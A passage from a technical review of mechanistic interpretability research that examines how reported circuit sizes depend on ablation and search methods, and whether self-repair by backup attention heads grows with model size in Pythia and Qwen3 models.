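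The shortcut is safe only if removing more components never restores the original answer. In the four models Oskin checked, this condition failed for 11% to 28% of the predictions that could be changed. The shortcut found the true minimum 84% to 100% of the time, and its worst error, on Llama-3.2 1B, was 25 components too many. These rates are rough because they come from only 25 to 37 predictions per model, but they are enough to rule out the shortcut. Oskin instead tries every length in turn, which is slower.

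Oskin attributes the reversals to self-repair, since each further removal changes what the remaining components compute. In the main model, removing top contributors lowered the answer's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. This is evidence of repair, though part of the gap comes from the final normalization. But a reversal can also happen without repair, because components are ranked by their support for the original answer, and the next one on the list may support the closest rival even more. Removing that component would bring the original answer back even if the other components' outputs stayed the same.

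Trying every length also finds the minimum only among sets that take components in order from the top of the ranking. Removing just the components ranked third and ninth might change the answer, but this search never tests that pair.

Enlarging a circuit until it works is also unreliable. Oskin traced predictions in Llama-3.2 1B back to the components that feed them, kept progressively larger versions of the resulting graph and ablated the rest. Graphs of 154 and 282 components each preserved the answer 12% of the time, graphs of 588 never did, and graphs of 1,724 did so 38% of the time. Oskin's explanation is that ablating most of the model puts it in an unnatural state, which differs with each set of components kept. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a working circuit will still work after components are added.

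The search that found sets of eight components starts with those whose removal changes the answer, adds the components they depend on, and then removes any that are unnecessary. Starting from random components led to sets of the same typical size, but often not to the same sets. About a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. Oskin describes all the sizes as upper bounds.

### The same task with different inputs and tests

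Makou and colleagues varied the inputs while keeping the task and the ablation fixed. In four of their five Pythia models, circuits for copying rare words were slightly larger than circuits for copying common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the rare-word circuit contained 3.2% of the edges and the common-word circuit contained 2.5%. This difference did not hold for a second task, subject-verb agreement.

Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds for ACDC, and moving one step up or down from their chosen value changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. The larger and smaller circuits supported the same conclusions about the task. Many edges near the threshold evidently matter little, but they make up a large part of the reported size.

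The strictness of the test can affect the reported size even more. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected, while the looser source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to the circuits for all five word groups gave an accuracy of about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test. A researcher could accept these shared edges as the circuit under the source-level test, but would have to add many more under the edge-level test.

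In the IOI retests, by contrast, keeping extra connections lowered the score. Some of the extra connections in GPT-2 small probably make the correct name less likely, whereas those in Pythia mostly help with copying. The looser test therefore does not always favour smaller circuits.

Makou and colleagues also took circuits they had found using resampling and tested them under other ablations. They started with the edges common to all five word groups, then added the edges that only one group had selected. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points under resampling, 14 under mean ablation and 0.4 under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, circuits in the three largest models performed close to chance. The search could drop any edge whose signal was the same in the normal and corrupted prompts, and zero ablation removes that signal. A circuit that works under zero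 ablation would presumably need to be larger.

### Which size should researchers report?

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one ablation is best. They start from the question of how well the model could have done without a given component. An ablation can hurt performance by deleting information the model needs, which is the effect they want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call "spoofing". To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

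$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\Big] .$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction when the component always outputs $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so their loss cannot be lower than the loss with the best constant. Resampling picks a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the minimum either. On IOI sentences, a typical component's loss with the best constant was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 33% of its loss under mean ablation and 18% of its loss under resampling.

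Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits under four kinds of ablation. With 1,000 edges, the circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the one under mean ablation, 88% less than the one under resampling, and 32% less than the one under counterfactual ablation, which takes each replacement activation from the same sentence with different names. They report loss at a fixed size, but their curves also imply that optimal ablation needs fewer edges to reach a given loss. Their best-known small circuit, with 385 edges, had 52% fewer edges than a comparable ACDC circuit, but that reduction came from a better search, since both circuits used counterfactual ablation.

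These figures also show that the word "resampling" is too vague. Li and Janson use it only for replacing activations with those from any other IOI sentence, while the resampling in the IOI retests is closer to what they call counterfactual ablation. At 1,000 edges, circuits under Li and Janson's resampling had more than five times the loss of circuits under counterfactual ablation.

Li and Janson also argue for their method by pointing out that hand-found circuits look nearly optimal only under it. With their method, the best IOI circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one, whereas under the other ablations, circuits smaller than the manual one had 84% to 85% less. This argument assumes that the manual circuit contains the right parts, which is doubtful because it fails the worst-case completeness test in its own paper.

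Optimal ablation also does not remove self-repair, because later components can still respond to the ablation. Ablating a head that has a perfect backup therefore does not increase the model's loss. This correctly shows that the model can do without the head, but it does not show whether the head does the job in the intact model. The best constant may even encourage repair. Li and Janson suggest that it may convey a lack of information, and a missing signal seems to be what activates backup name movers.

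The replacement constants also vary with how the method is applied. Li and Janson adjust them together with the circuit, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. Mueller and colleagues compute a constant for every component before searching for the circuit. They also optimize for performance on the task's text rather than closeness to the model's predictions.

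In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their zero-ablation experiments on six tasks with mean ablation, and their conclusions held. This provides little evidence about how ablation affects circuit size, because they fixed in advance the share of components that each prompt's circuit would contain. Agreement between ablations also doesn't establish which components belong in the circuit. When they ranked components with two different methods, the two circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas circuits for two different tasks shared 56% on average when the same method, EAP-IG, found both.

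Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts does not define an optimal circuit until researchers also specify the ablation and the measure of success. They still consider some choices better than others, and think that a circuit described by its connections or token positions should be tested on those connections or positions. Makou and colleagues likewise define a circuit relative to the method. It is safest to treat circuit size the same way, because optimal ablation suits only one of the questions a researcher might have, and a range of results is hard to interpret without the method behind each one. By this standard, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit do not conflict with the roughly 20 that García-Carrasco and colleagues kept, because Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit that would also respond to damage as the model does, while García-Carrasco and colleagues wanted the smallest model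 that still gave the right name.

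## Does compensation grow with model size?

In the best controlled comparison, larger models compensated less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* tested six models from the Pythia family on IOI sentences. The three smallest restored everything they lost, while the two largest restored about a third. One might expect the opposite, because a larger model has more layers after any given head and more heads in each layer to make up for a loss.

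Whether compensation grows with model size depends on how it is measured. In Pythia, larger models restored a smaller share of the loss. More heads helped restore it, but they made up roughly the same small share of all heads. Circuit size is a separate question, because a circuit can also grow for reasons unrelated to repair.

### Six models trained on the same text

Pythia suits this question because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order. The six models also do the task about equally well. Each ranks the right name above the wrong one at least 99% of the time, and their logit differences range from 3.95 to 5.05. Differences in ability are therefore unlikely to explain differences in repair.

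The researchers zeroed retrieval heads, their term for heads that attend to the right name and promote it. In each model, they removed these heads in order of contribution until the direct loss was close to a common target, partly weakening the last head where necessary. Removing the same number from each model would not have been a fair test, because the top ten contributed about 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another. They calibrated the removals on 1,000 sentences and measured the results on 2,000 new ones.

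In the table, "responding heads" are the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the remaining heads' positive response, excluding heads that specialize in copy suppression.

| Pythia model | Layers × heads per layer | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored | Responding heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 24 × 16 | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 9 | 2.3% |
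| 1B | 16 × 8 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1.4B | 24 × 16 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 14 | 3.6% |
| 2.8B | 32 × 32 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 19 | 1.9% |
| 6.9B | 32 × 32 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 32 | 3.1% |
| 12B | 36 × 40 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 34 | 2.4% |

A negative fall means that the model did slightly better without the heads. Most of the decline comes between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The 1B model restored the most, which looks out of place by parameter count, but it also has the fewest layers and heads of the six. When the models are grouped by number of heads instead, the share restored never rises as the number of heads increases. This is the opposite of what the argument from spare heads predicts, although six models are too few to tell which aspect of size matters. There is also only one trained model of each size, so chance differences between training runs could explain some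 of the drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

Most of the other tests in the study also found less compensation in larger models. When the researchers removed ten heads from each model regardless of their contribution, the share restored fell from about 80% at 410M to 29% at 12B. They also damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. In Pythia-410M, 55% of the direct loss reached the output, compared with 91% in the 12B model. In Meta's OPT models, the figure rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. The researchers could not match the damage from rounding across models, so this comparison is looser. When they removed a random half of the heads, repair showed no steady trend with size.

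### Where the repair went

The researchers measured how much of the repair came from each source. They froze the responding heads at their outputs from the intact run, and the last column of the table gives the extra fall in the logit difference that resulted.

| Pythia model | Weaker copy suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Extra fall when responding heads are frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
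| 410M | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 1B | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.4B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Part of their explanation is that larger models suppress the answer less even when intact. The copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 (25% of its final value) in the 410M model, but by only 0.2 (5%) in the 12B model. The 12B model therefore has less suppression to release when its retrieval heads fail.

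This explains the 410M model but not the step. In the 1B and 1.4B models, weaker suppression contributed nothing and other heads did nearly all the repair. At 2.8B, the other heads' contribution dropped from 0.75 to 0.09, while that of weaker suppression rose. The researchers counted only two heads as suppression heads in every model, out of 128 heads in the 1B model and 1,440 in the 12B, so they may have missed more of the suppression in the larger models. That would change how repair is divided between weaker suppression and other heads, but not the total.

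The researchers suggest that larger models are more specialized and form the answer with less need for later correction. In the four smaller models, the intermediate layers favour the right name over the wrong one more strongly than the final output does, so something later must reduce this margin. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the margin is highest at the output. But when the researchers compared the right name with the average word instead of the wrong name, the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models. The specialization account is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin because the pattern depends on the comparison used.

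Backups can still be working when the net response is small. In the 12B model, the other heads contributed a net 0.07, yet freezing the 34 responding heads caused a drop of 0.30. The net figure also includes heads that do worse after the ablation. The researchers suggest that a response spread over many heads may contain more changes that cancel out, but they haven't tested whether this explains the trend.

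The net figure understates compensation in the 2.8B model. When the researchers froze the responding heads and the suppression heads together, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.48 to 1.77, twice the contribution they had removed. By this measure, those heads prevented a further fall of 1.29 logits, more than in any other model, but much of that protection offset further damage downstream. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the share restored was low and the protection was also weak, at 0.34 and 0.44 logits. The evidence for a decline is therefore stronger for the two largest models than for the 2.8B.

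In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from other heads, but freezing it caused a drop of only 0.10. Freezing the suppression heads as well increased the drop to 1.04 and left almost no net repair. The suppression heads had apparently compensated for the frozen backup head by suppressing less. The count of one for this model therefore includes only the head that normally responds and omits other components that could.

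### Comparisons between families

Other studies cover a range of model sizes but cannot show a trend. Rushing and Nanda tested models with up to seven billion parameters, but they do not claim that self-repair grows or shrinks with size. They plotted repair in logits, so a model whose heads contribute more to the logits could show more repair without restoring a larger share of the lost contribution. They also used less text for some models than for others.

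When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, GPT-2 small restored 89% of their direct contribution, compared with about 70% for the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B. This is consistent with compensation declining with model size, but the two experiments also differ in the task, the parts ablated, the type of ablation and whether training used dropout.

The eight-model test by Gong and colleagues shows no consistent trend with size either. Ablating their ten selected heads did 1.9 times as much damage as ablating random ones in Pythia-160M, 6.6 times as much in Pythia-410M and 5.0 times as much in Pythia-1.4B. Among the models with seven or eight billion parameters, the ratio was 2.8 for OLMo-2, 2.9 for Llama 3.1 and 22.5 for Qwen2.5. These ratios do not measure how much of the damage each model compensated for. Ten heads are also about 7% of the heads in Pythia-160M but only 1% of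 those in Llama 3.1 8B.

Model families also differ in architecture. An MLP can respond to a head in its own layer in GPT-2, but not in Pythia. Training can also change how much a model compensates for a head, even when the model's size stays the same. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair of name mover 9.9 increased as the researchers fine-tuned a model on IOI sentences. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup name movers are responsible, but they did not establish either cause.

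### A circuit of 189 heads

Gao and Gao found a much larger circuit for in-context learning than the 26-head IOI circuit. They gave Qwen3-4B up to twelve sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for one class and "bar" for the other, and asked it to label a new one. In their account, about twenty heads write the class of each example sentence into the label that follows it. At the end of the new sentence, about ninety "readers" attend to labels attached to the matching class and copy them. Heads in the last layers turn the result into scores for the labels. About two dozen "brakes" push against the most recent label.

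To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the chosen heads and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt that used the same pair of labels. They replaced outputs only at the last token, so the heads that process the example sentences ran normally. The table gives the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label.

| Heads kept at the last token | Margin with labels such as "foo" | Margin with labels such as "zorp" |
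|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 chosen heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 chosen heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table come to 49% and 59%, or 60% and 77% when averages replace the missing heads. With 189 heads, 16% of the model's 1,152, the circuit does better than the intact model. Gao and Gao attribute this to the late heads left out, which on balance reduce the margin.

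A circuit can do better on the task without being more faithful to the model. The 79-head circuit's margins differ from the intact model's by 0.28 and 0.47, and the 189-head circuit's differ by 0.89 and 1.26, so the smaller circuit is closer to the model on these labels.

Gao and Gao noticed that the earlier 79 heads did poorly when the labels were real words such as "animal" and "food", so they searched again on those prompts and found 110 more. With word labels, 2.87 of the intact model's margin comes from the examples rather than the meaning of the labels. The earlier set lost about three-quarters of this part, while the full set of 189 loses only 0.16 of it. On prompts with made-up labels, the added heads attend in much the same way but barely matter. The circuit therefore grew because Gao and Gao widened the task, not because they damaged the readers and looked for heads that took over.

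Some of the 189 heads could still be backups, but the number is unknown because Gao and Gao did not apply the 2022 criterion, which tests a head after removing others. They write that minimality is "where our account departs from a sparse circuit". Their other results suggest that much of the circuit consists of heads that each contribute a little in the intact model.

No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads even without redundancy. The real number is larger. When Gao and Gao changed the class of the new sentence without ablating any heads, 14 heads wrote half of the resulting change in the output and 46 wrote 80% of it.

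Compensation between readers also seems limited. With labels such as "zorp", removing 17 of the top 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four still left a drop of 0.46, and multiplying it by eight was worse. The readers therefore do not all carry the same information. This does not rule out a later head taking over part of their work.

One result that looks like backup at first resembles weaker suppression more than an idle head taking over. In layers 22 and 23, removing all the heads not yet in the circuit lowered the margin by 0.36, although their separate effects added up to a loss of only 0.01. That total is small because it includes heads whose removal raised the margin. The separate losses from heads whose removal lowered it add up to 0.32, nearly the whole joint loss. Most of the difference therefore comes from heads that were harmful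 in the intact model and stopped being harmful once the others were gone.

One could measure the backup share directly by removing the reader heads and freezing the other heads at their outputs from the intact model, as Gong and colleagues did for the IOI circuit.

The same method gave circuits of 163 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 122 in SmolLM3-3B. All three models have three to four billion parameters, but they have different numbers of attention heads per layer. Qwen's circuit has the most heads but makes up the smallest share of its model's total, at 16%, compared with 24% for Llama and 21% for SmolLM3.

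### More heads to count

Gao and Gao also compared four sizes of Qwen3. They removed heads in the later layers one at a time and counted the heads whose removal reliably lowered the margin (readers) or raised it (brakes).

| Qwen3 model | Heads tested | Readers | Brakes | Both as share of tested heads | Largest reader effect, share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 288 | 70 | 13 | 29% | 22% |
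| 1.7B | 288 | 48 | 13 | 21% | 18% |
| 4B | 640 | 89 | 56 | 23% | 18% |
| 8B | 640 | 103 | 32 | 21% | 15% |

The two larger models have more readers and brakes, but not as a larger share of their heads. The counts leave out backups that become active only when other heads fail, because Gao and Gao removed only one head at a time. Better performance may also inflate the larger models' counts. The margin with labels such as "foo" rises from 0.32 in the smallest model to 2.43 in the largest, and an effect that is a fixed fraction of the margin is easier to detect when the margin is large.

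Pythia shows much the same pattern. In each of the six models, between 21% and 28% of the heads met the study's fixed threshold for retrieval heads. The 12B model has about four times as many of these heads as the 410M model (389 versus 98), but their share of all heads is similar. Reporting only the counts could therefore give the false impression that the function takes up much more of the larger model.

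In the Qwen3 results, the largest effect of removing one reader fell from 22% of the margin to 15% as model size increased. These results don't support the argument that compensation might not grow because larger models rely more on single specialized heads, with nothing to replace them. Other tasks may differ. Ahmad and colleagues found that true-or-false verdicts depended heavily on one or two neurons, but they didn't test smaller models on that task.

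Circuits found by automated search also tend to be larger in larger models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found this correlation in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but circuit size also fluctuated considerably during training even when the algorithm stayed the same. A larger circuit is therefore weak evidence of more compensation. A very large model also does not always need a very large circuit. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that write the answer letter to multiple-choice questions in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

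Whether the number of backups grows with size can depend on the cut-off. The Pythia counts of responding heads rise from 9 at 410M to 34 at 12B because the rule adds heads until they cover 90% of the positive response, which takes more heads when the response is spread thinly. Wang and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 2% of the logit difference for the backups in GPT-2 small. The single responding head in Pythia-1B would easily pass a similar cut-off, as its response was about one logit, or 20% of the model's logit difference. In the 12B model, freezing the 34 responding heads reduced the logit difference by an average of less than 0.01 logits per head, or about 0.2%. Few of these heads would be likely to pass, so a fixed cut-off could find fewer backups in the larger model.
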